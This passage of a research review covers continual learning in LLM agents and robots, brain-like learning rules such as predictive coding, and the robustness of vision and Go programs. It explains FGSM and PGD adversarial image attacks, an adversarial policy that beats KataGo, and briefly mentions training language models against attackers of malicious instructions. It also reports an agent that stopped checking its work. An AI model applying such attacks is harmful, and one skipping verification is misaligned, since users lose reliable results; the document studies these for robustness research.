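Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google, compare an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A transformer's attention mechanism responds to every new token and its stored knowledge stays fixed, but it has no component that updates at a rate in between.

Their continuum memory system fills this gap with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 100 tokens, the next every 1,000 and the next every 10,000. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still contain it, and the fast block can recover it from there. The team's model, Hope, combines this chain with a module that learns how to modify itself.

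The researchers tested versions of Hope on tasks that kept adding new categories of text, such as types of question that customers ask a bank. Hope was more accurate than the other continual learning methods they tested, including one that kept the examples in the model's context. They also describe how to start the memory blocks from a pretrained model's weights, which would avoid the expense of Javed's approach.

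These results make different update speeds look promising, but sorting text into categories is a narrow test. The slow blocks also change eventually, so a long enough run could erase old knowledge. The team imitated only the brain's rapid stabilising of new memories and left out replay during sleep, which it considers at least as important.

### Adapting, then starting again

Test-time training is a more limited way to change an LLM's weights while people are using it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training to predict the next token on the text it is reading, which compresses the text into its weights. Earlier training prepares the weights to learn well this way. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, because it didn't have to look back over every earlier token.

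This reduces the computing resources needed to process long documents, but it isn't lifelong learning. Behrouz and colleagues point out that a model loses what it learns through test-time training once the current context is gone.

Robots can use a similar method to correct their world models. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from New York University that follows the planning cycle of the 2022 design by LeCun, a co-author, but also updates its world model between plans. After carrying out the first few actions of a plan, the system compares the result with its prediction and adjusts the model slightly, using up to five recent observations. It then makes the next plan with the corrected model.

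Each correction is a single small update to a few layers and adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to a round of planning. In a simulated task of pushing a block to a target position, a model trained on little data succeeded in 28.1% of attempts with fixed weights and 60.8% with adaptation. A fixed model trained on 16 times as much data succeeded in 43.5%. In unfamiliar mazes, adapting the most suitable layers raised the success rate from 53.3% to 78.7% with one planning method.

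The method helped much less when the researchers painted the block red, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from the target. A few small updates can correct what a model already represents, but they can't easily teach it to represent something new.

AdaJEPA also returns to the original pretrained model at the start of every episode. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), which builds on AdaJEPA, confirms that the system discards both its changes and its stored observations after each task. Resetting prevents lasting damage to its old skills but also stops it from accumulating new ones, so a robot that worked out how to push a red block would have to work it out again the next time.

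### Notes instead of new weights

Most deployed LLM agents avoid the problem by not updating their weights. They keep their history in a long context, write notes to themselves, or save documents in a database and retrieve the relevant ones later.

A company can read, correct or delete an agent's notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can easily tell where in the weights a user's birthday is stored, let alone delete it. Notes can also improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved the outcomes of its tasks and people's corrections. With Mistral Large as its model, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that retrieved from an unchanging set of documents.

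But an agent with more notes doesn't always do better. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested several LLM systems on sequences of related tasks. In one, an agent had to answer 40 questions about a database with obscure names for its tables and columns. An agent that remembered what the names meant could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the names changed, and it had to discard some of what it had learned. The researchers measured learning as:

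gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still have gained, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had an average gain of 25.4% and beat every system with a specially designed memory. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date, and the researchers didn't test any method that changes weights.

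*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison between learning in context and learning in weights. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments. The model attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before it could learn from them. One version of the model kept successful past attempts in its context. Another updated a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, and a third did both. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

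| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Simulated science laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Context helped far more than weight updates did, and adding weight updates to context raised the average by only about two points. Another method of updating the weights, in which the model learned from a version of itself that had seen extra feedback, averaged 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

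However, the two kinds of learning had different effects on the agent's behaviour. With past attempts in its context, the agent repeated fewer lookups, but it also skipped useful checks. By the end of one sequence of database tasks, it submitted every answer without running a single test query. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, the agent went back to checking its work and still made few unnecessary lookups. A record of past attempts seems to be a good way to store facts about an environment, while training may be better for instilling habits.

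*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that this difference is fundamental. An agent that only saves notes begins each session with the same underlying abilities, however much it has written down, and may need many more examples to combine what it knows in new ways. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a practical problem with long-term use. Retrieval gets worse as a history grows, because outdated and low-quality entries accumulate and the agent retrieves them instead of better ones.

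Biological-style continual learning looks unnecessary so far for office and programming tasks over a few dozen attempts. Notes use fewer resources, are easier to correct and usually work better. The case for changing the weights is stronger where knowledge is hard to put into words, as when a robot is predicting how a block will slide, or where a history grows too long to search reliably. Even there, the evidence is thin. AdaJEPA discards its corrections after every task, and the longest sequence in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment had 44 tasks, far fewer than the 2,000 over which Dohare and colleagues' networks stopped learning.

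## Do brain-like algorithms outperform standard deep learning?

AlphaGo Zero, DreamerV3 and continual backpropagation imitate some of what animals do, but they all learn by backpropagation rather than by imitating how neurons change. Other systems copy the brain's mechanisms, including local learning rules, processing at several speeds and the repeating circuits of the cortex. These systems have recently matched standard deep learning on some small and medium-sized tasks, but they have seldom beaten it. When they have, the improvement often came from something other than the brain-like part.

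### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation

In the late 1980s, Grossberg and Francis Crick both doubted that the brain could send error signals back through its layers as backpropagation does.

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) describes two serious objections to the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation. One is that the error signal has to return through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections and some way to keep their strengths equal. The other is that the error signal must not change the neurons' activity on its way back, whereas known feedback in the brain does. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026)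 adds that the forward and backward passes have to happen at separate times, whereas an animal can't stop seeing while its brain processes errors.

These objections rule out the brain using an exact copy of backpropagation, but it might still do something with a similar effect. Many local learning rules are attempts to work out what that could be.

### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below and learns from its errors. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz adapted the idea to train ordinary neural networks, with predictions running from the input to the output.

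Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, illustrate the method with a two-layer network that has one unit in the middle. Let x be the input, h the activity of the middle unit and y the correct output. The weights w₁ and w₂ connect the input to the middle unit and the middle unit to the output. The network has two prediction errors:

e₁ = h − w₁x

e₂ = y − w₂h

Training tries to reduce a quantity called the energy, which is ½e₁² + ½e₂². For each example, it does this in two stages:

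1. Settling: keep the weights fixed and repeat h ← h + η(w₂e₂ − e₁) until h stops changing.
2. Learning: keep h fixed and update the weights, w₁ ← w₁ + αe₁x and w₂ ← w₂ + αe₂h.

The small numbers η and α are step sizes. Suppose the input and both weights are 1 and the correct output is 3. At first h is 1 and the network would output 1, so e₁ is 0 and e₂ is 2. The output error raises h, which shrinks e₂ but creates an error at the middle unit. The two errors balance at 1 each when h reaches 2. The learning stage then changes w₁ by α × 1 and w₂ by α × 2. Backpropagation would change both by α × 2.

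Each weight update uses only the activity at one end of the connection and the error at the other, so the learning rule is local. Standard predictive coding is still open to objection, though, because the settling stage uses w₂ to send the error back. According to Seely and Gould, relaxed versions avoid this.

Settling before learning might also be an advantage. Backpropagation calculates each weight's change as if the other weight would stay the same. If α is 0.5, it raises both weights to 2, so the network's next answer is 4, which is too high. Predictive coding raises them to 1.5 and 2, so the answer is 3, which is correct. A smaller step would also have stopped backpropagation from overshooting, so this example doesn't prove that predictive coding is better. But *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) finds that predictive coding reduces interference during learning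 in linear networks, so the benefit may not depend on these particular numbers.

### How local rules caught up on images

Brain-like algorithms did poorly in early tests on large image collections. In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested two families of these algorithms. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, while target propagation learns to run the network in reverse to give each layer a target output. Some versions did come close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

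On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, feedback alignment got 93% of the test images wrong and target propagation got 98% to 99% wrong. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong. Backpropagation's error rate was 71%, itself a poor result, because the team had not let the networks use convolution. (Convolution requires many units to share exactly the same weights, and there is no evidence that neurons do this.)

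The team warned against concluding that such rules could never work. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) soon supported that warning, reporting results close to backpropagation's on ImageNet when the feedback connections had the same signs as the forward ones but different strengths. This rule still needed a separate error signal.

Predictive coding had trouble training deep networks. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of predictive coding with backpropagation on standard tasks. The table gives the best accuracy each reached on CIFAR-10, in percent.

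| Network | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 (5 layers) | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| VGG-7 (7 layers) | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| VGG-9 (9 layers) | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | 70.4 | 93.2 |

Extra layers helped backpropagation and hurt predictive coding. The errors tend to stay near the output, so the early layers hardly learn.

*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) showed that a local rule can train networks of up to 128 layers when the signals between layers are rescaled. The networks were tested only on handwritten digits, with about 98% accuracy, and on small pictures of clothing, with about 89%. Pinchetti and colleagues' networks did as well on both with only three hidden layers, so neither task needed a very deep network.

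Seely and Gould spread the learning signal more evenly by giving each layer a running total of its past errors. Their method matched backpropagation on the clothing pictures at every depth they tried, up to 128 layers.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the strongest result on a large task. Its ten-layer convolutional network was the first predictive coding network to learn full-size ImageNet. The network's top five guesses did not include the correct category for 13.2% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation.

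Predictive coding normally fixes the output at the right answer during training. Kerjan's team instead nudged the output slightly towards that answer, then divided the resulting weight changes by the strength of the nudge. In the two-layer example, a nudge of strength 0.01 gives changes of about α × 1.96 and α × 2.00, almost the same as backpropagation's. The difference disappears as the nudge shrinks towards zero.

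Researchers have closed much of the gap by making predictive coding behave more like backpropagation. Seely and Gould's method converges to backpropagation's exact updates in linear networks. This is encouraging for neuroscientists studying how a brain could learn through many layers. But an algorithm that makes the same updates as backpropagation will learn the same things, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a more general system. It also loses the possible benefit of letting the network's activity settle before updating its weights, as Seely and Gould acknowledge about their own method.

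Predictive coding might do better in networks that take advantage of the way its signals settle. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) joins the end of a short network to its beginning, so that signals go round the loop until they settle. Longer settling has much the same effect as adding layers. With one way of reading out the answer, such a loop reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.5% for a much larger predictive coding network.

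The researchers also trained an 8.7-million-parameter language model this way. On Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 110.8, compared with 112.6 for the same model trained with conventionally calculated gradients. The difference is small, and both the model and its training set of 48 million tokens were small too. The K2 Team's largest model trained on about 300,000 times as many tokens.

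Comparing local rules with backpropagation isn't entirely fair, since today's chips suit backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, argue that mainstream chips favour large, regular batches of arithmetic and handle scattered local updates less efficiently. Their survey finds that networks now compute in much more varied ways, but the largest ones still depend on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. Local rules might do better on other hardware, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

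### Resembling the brain is a different achievement

A network can process images more like a brain does without performing better on visual tasks. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) compared several networks with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. Their main network learned from video by a local form of predictive coding. In 14 comparisons with two standard vision networks, it resembled the visual cortex significantly more closely in 7 and significantly less closely in none. But the standard networks were the best at recognising actions in videos.

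The local learning rule doesn't seem to explain the resemblance either. When Gütlin and colleagues trained the same design by backpropagation, it also compared well with the standard networks. Versions that followed the classic theory more literally, by subtracting each prediction from the incoming signal, resembled the brain less. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reports that even an untrained network can be closer to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than a trained one. A network's wiring and the way researchers measure similarity can evidently matter as much as how the network learns.

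### What made the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work?

A network can also be organised like the brain but learn by conventional methods. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a network, HRM, with two connected modules that run at different speeds. The fast module works on details for several steps, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new context. This cycle repeats several times, and each round starts from the results of the previous one. HRM's designers based this structure on the cortex, whose regions form a hierarchy and operate on different timescales.

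HRM had only 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples for each kind of problem. Its designers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 made up of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. HRM scored higher than some much larger language models of the time, which seemed to be strong evidence that copying the brain's hierarchy helps.

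HRM scored 32% when the ARC Prize team tested it on puzzles the team had kept hidden, which is still impressive for such a small network. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it came within about five percentage points of HRM. The repeated rounds of refinement mattered much more, as a single round added 13 points compared with none.

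The team also found that HRM could reach most of its score without learning from other puzzles. Before the test, HRM normally trained on other puzzles as well as the worked examples that came with each test puzzle. When the team trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% after the usual training. HRM also needed an identifying code for each puzzle and could use only codes from its training. It therefore had to train again before attempting a new puzzle, which seriously limits its generality.

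Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the fast module alone performed about as well as the full system. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that recurrence (repeated use of the same weights) is necessary, but that hierarchy does not clearly improve accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The two modules did take on different roles, and the slow one held most of the information about the solution.

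In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler design that dropped the biological rationale. It uses a single small network that repeatedly updates its current answer and a kind of scratchpad. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's changes made the training less brain-like. HRM backpropagated through only the last step of its reasoning, a shortcut that its designers defended partly on biological grounds. She backpropagated through a full cycle of reasoning instead, which raised her model's accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%.

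A brain-inspired system can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the inspiration. HRM's score was compatible with the theory about hierarchy, but only the ablations could test it. Recurrence is brain-like too, because the cortex has many loops. But engineers have used recurrent networks for decades, and the success of those networks doesn't support the more specific claim about slow and fast modules.

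Biology may still have been a useful source of ideas, since the Tiny Recursive Model began as a simplification of HRM. Salvatori and Forasassi then borrowed the repeated rounds from both models for their predictive coding network. With a tenth of the parameters, the new version solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in one attempt, compared with 68.2% for the version without repeated rounds.

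### Monty and AXIOM

The Thousand Brains Project copies a different part of the brain's organisation. It follows technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins's theory that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns that each learn models of whole objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, a first, deliberately simple system based on this idea. Each of Monty's learning modules represents a column and receives signals from a small moving sensor.

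Suppose Monty is exploring a mug. A module records what it senses and where on the mug, like a person using one fingertip. A curved surface could belong to a mug or a bowl, so the module moves its sensor to a place where the two differ, such as the handle. Several modules can also sense different places at once and vote on what the object is, which takes fewer movements.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty recognises objects robustly, learns new ones quickly and continually, and needs little computation. Monty is less likely to forget old objects because it stores a separate model of each one, so learning about a mug doesn't change its model of a bowl. But separate storage would probably protect old knowledge even in a system that doesn't resemble the cortex. The tests were also narrow. Monty had to identify simulated household objects and their orientation, which is much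 simpler than understanding a busy kitchen or cooking in one.

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, is based on active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent chooses actions that should bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty about the world. *AXIOM* (2025) describes how the system divides each image into objects and learns typical movements such as falling, sliding and bouncing. The system also learns what happens when objects meet, for example that a ball changes direction when it hits a paddle. It updates its beliefs after every frame without backpropagation, and adds new components when the existing ones don't fit what it observes.

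AXIOM learned several games within 10,000 steps each and did at least as well as DreamerV3 over that short period. However, its developers designed the games, which are simple, two-dimensional and have clearly separate objects. Such games suit AXIOM because it is built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that move and collide. This assumption probably accounts for much of its speed, which would fit Zador's view that animals learn quickly because they are born with useful structure. A fairer test of active inference would give a conventional agent the same built-in knowledge about objects and include scenes where objects are hard to separate, such as smoke or a pile of laundry.

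### Learning from a child's share of language

Children provide the best-known evidence that brains learn more efficiently than today's networks. Even at the highest estimate of word exposure in *Once Upon a Time*, a child would need almost 200,000 years to encounter as many words as there were tokens in the pretraining of the K2 Team's largest model.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. A child also learns from sights, sounds, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. An LLM learns far more facts than any child, and also learns many languages and how to program. Nobody knows how much text an LLM would need to learn only what a 13-year-old knows.

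The BabyLM Challenge tests part of the question. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited researchers to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words from a collection inspired by what children hear and read. The organisers tested every model in the same way, mostly on grammar and language understanding.

Many teams in the first BabyLM Challenge trained their models on simple material before complex material, but this mostly didn't help, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The winning entries used LTG-BERT, an improved version of a standard transformer. They outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, but only on the challenge's tests, which don't require much general knowledge.

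*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) similarly reports that the best entry combined two ordinary training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. In the track where models could learn from images as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Across the challenge, models that used more computation in training generally did better, so teams were partly making up for scarce data with extra computing.

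BabyLM therefore gives little evidence that copying a child's curriculum is the way to close the gap. Better architectures and training tasks have helped more. Children's experience may still matter, because sorted text lacks most of what makes that experience useful to a child, such as the chance to ask what a word means or point at a dog to hear its name.

### Saving energy

Brain-like algorithms might be useful even if they never make AI more general. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) explains that with local rules, less information passes between layers and the layers can update in parallel. This could save a lot of energy on suitable hardware, where moving data uses more energy than arithmetic.

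Most of these energy savings have not yet been achieved. On ordinary chips, predictive coding needs extra computation for settling, and Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about equal to the number of layers. They say it is unclear whether hardware could run predictive coding networks efficiently. Even if it could, a network that recognised the same 1,000 categories using a thousandth of the power would be no more general. Lower energy use could help indirectly, since a battery-powered robot can keep learning all day only if learning takes very little power.

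## Are brain-like and self-taught systems harder to fool and easier to understand?

A network that is no more accurate than others could still be more trustworthy. Researchers can measure robustness and, less precisely, understandability. Some imitations of biology have made image recognition clearly more robust. But programs that learned from their own experience have had serious weaknesses, even when they played games far better than any person.

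### How to fool an image network

Image corruptions are ordinary damage such as blur, noise, snow or heavy compression. People cope with them well, but a network's accuracy can drop sharply even when the damage is mild. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer, often with changes too small for people to see.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a very simple network takes the 150,528 numbers in a photograph (224 × 224 pixels, with three colours each), which range from 0 to 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and labels the photograph "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The total falls by 150,528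 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, which may well change the label from "cat" to something else. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.015.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to deep networks:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient shows which way to change each number to increase the network's error, and ε limits the size of the change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps instead of one. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

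### A simulated visual cortex

In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the primate cortex, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. The simulation consists of fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes of particular angles and widths. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) explains that the filters follow distributions measured in real neurons and that the simulation adds neuron-like randomness. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the resulting improvement in robustness to attacks "remarkable".

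The exact match to biology accounts for only part of the benefit. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes a version whose filters had the same general form, but with evenly spread properties instead of those measured in biology. Its robustness to image corruptions was 8.72% lower in relative terms, so a network that classified 30% of damaged images correctly would fall to about 27%. The added randomness may also explain some of the protection against attacks, since it makes it harder for an attacker to calculate the most effective change to an image.

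Different kinds of robustness can also conflict. According to the survey, removing the filters for the finest details made the network easier to attack but better at recognising blurred images.

### Growing up with blurry vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. This may be useful, because children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image fit together, even after surgery. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar start. They used decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to improve the sharpness, contrast and colour of the training images on the same schedule. In the main version, each pass through the data represented two months of life.

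Standard networks rely heavily on texture. If a picture has the outline of an aeroplane and the skin of an elephant, they tend to classify it as an elephant. When shape and texture conflict, adults choose the shape about 96% of the time, whereas the researchers' standard network chose it 34% of the time. The infant-like training raised the network's figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on how severe the early limits were.

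The table gives the percentage of images the networks classified correctly under the study's strongest attacks. FGM is closely related to FGSM.

| Attack | Standard training | Infant-like training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17 | 40 |
| FGM | 13 | 32 |
| PGD | 11 | 39 |

The infant-like network was also about twice as accurate as the standard one on images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with severe quality defects. However, it still misclassified 61% of the images under the PGD attack, and it was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network on undamaged images.

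Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those in their training, but the infant-like network usually handled ordinary image damage better and needed less than a quarter of the computing time. It was also about twice as accurate under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Lu and colleagues count impulse noise as an attack, but random noise is a much weaker test than an opponent who searches for the network's mistakes. Anyone who expects a determined attacker still has good reason to use adversarial training.

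Image contrast was the most important factor, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. The order of training also mattered. The network relied less on shape when the researchers showed it the same range of degraded images in a random sequence. In the BabyLM Challenge, however, ordering text from simple to complex mostly didn't help. One possible reason is that poor early vision hides texture, a misleading shortcut, while simple sentences don't obviously hide anything misleading.

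The main experiments trained networks by backpropagation on photographs labelled by people, so they imitated a child's changing eyesight but not self-directed learning. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to self-learning by training models without labels on videos of objects, with colour and sharpness increasing over time. The researchers still chose the videos and the schedule. These models too became more robust to image corruptions.

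### Teaching networks what people find similar

A network can also become more robust by learning directly from people's judgements. In an odd-one-out test, a person shown a lizard, a dog and a fern might pick the fern because it isn't an animal. A standard network might pick the dog because the lizard and the fern have similar colours and textures.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained a "teacher" network to reproduce people's choices in this test. They then ran the teacher on a huge number of new image combinations and used its answers to fine-tune several existing vision models. On the broadest distinctions, such as animals versus objects, one model had matched people's choices only 36% of the time. After fine-tuning, every model matched them at least 65% of the time.

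The models' accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Nobody altered these photographs to attack a network, so the result concerns unusual images, not deliberate deception. The models improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when given a single labelled example of each category.

Google DeepMind (2025) described this research as a step towards more trustworthy AI when it appeared in Nature. However, it is not evidence for self-learning, because the models became more robust by receiving more human knowledge, which is the opposite of what Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends.

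### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing millions of games against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

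The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined 10 million. The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into an unusual kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. For most of the game, and often until one move before its position collapsed, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%.

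People could exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. They also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already started a small share of the program's practice games from examples of the troublesome positions. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. They also trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how each did against an attacker trained to beat it. More search makes a program harder to beat, so the original's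 result is even worse than it looks.

| Program | Continuations examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Practice from example positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time. But a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as KataGo won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 continuations a move, and 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea. A person who understood one of them would find the others no harder to stop, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

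### Why practice against yourself leaves gaps

In theory, self-play can produce a player that nobody can exploit if it explores every possibility, but real programs can't explore them all. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock will lose to a new version that always plays paper, which will lose to one that always plays scissors, which will lose to rock. Each version beats the previous one, but they are all easy to beat.

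KataGo beats professionals, most amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, although players as strong as KataGo were not expected to be part of such a circle. This is probably because KataGo learned to judge positions from games between near-identical copies of itself. If no copy would steer a game into a certain kind of position, the network gets almost no examples of it and has little basis for estimating its value. Searching further ahead helps only partly, because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

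Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the transformer had the same weakness, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Image networks that learn from human-labelled photographs also fail under attack, so human data might not have protected KataGo. The Go results show that a system can teach itself to play far better than people and still make mistakes a novice could avoid.

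The same thing could happen to a robot that chooses its own experience. If it slips on a wet floor early on and avoids wet floors from then on, it will never learn to cross one safely. Its record would look excellent until it had to cross a wet floor.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents that learned small poker games by self-play. An opponent that could remove some of the agents' options did more damage when it chose carefully which ones to remove than when it removed them at random. In one family of games, its advantage increased with the size of the game. The agents did not recover with more training.

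Training against more varied opponents may make systems harder to fool. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised against a league of different players. In 2026, *GPT-Red* reported that language models became steadily more robust to malicious instructions when they trained against an attacker that also learned.

Continual learning might also help. KataGo's weights were fixed during these games, so it could lose the same way repeatedly, whereas a person would probably change tactics after two or three losses. Training KataGo against any one attack took fairly little compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, though nobody has yet shown that such a defence would keep up with the attacker.

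### Can people learn what AlphaZero knows?

KataGo's weakness also shows that people can use a system for years without understanding what it has failed to learn. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attacker found it.

Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. This follows from one of their arguments for learning from experience. They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect a self-learning system to discover more efficient ones, which might not use words at all.

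AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess without seeing a human game. Researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its network's activity, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. This suggests that players who face the same rules discover some of the same ideas.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people had not discovered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one for each unit in a layer of the network. For a given position, they compared the layer's activity along the continuation AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with its activity along a worse one (z⁻), then solved this problem:

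minimise the sum of the absolute values in v, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The product v · z measures how strongly a concept is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better plan at every step, and the minimisation keeps the concept simple by setting most numbers in v to zero.

This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. To select useful concepts, the researchers gave examples of each to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because they didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

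Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved some chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
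| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, showed no change on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opposing king and later gave up its queen for a long-term advantage, a plan the grandmaster solving it had missed.

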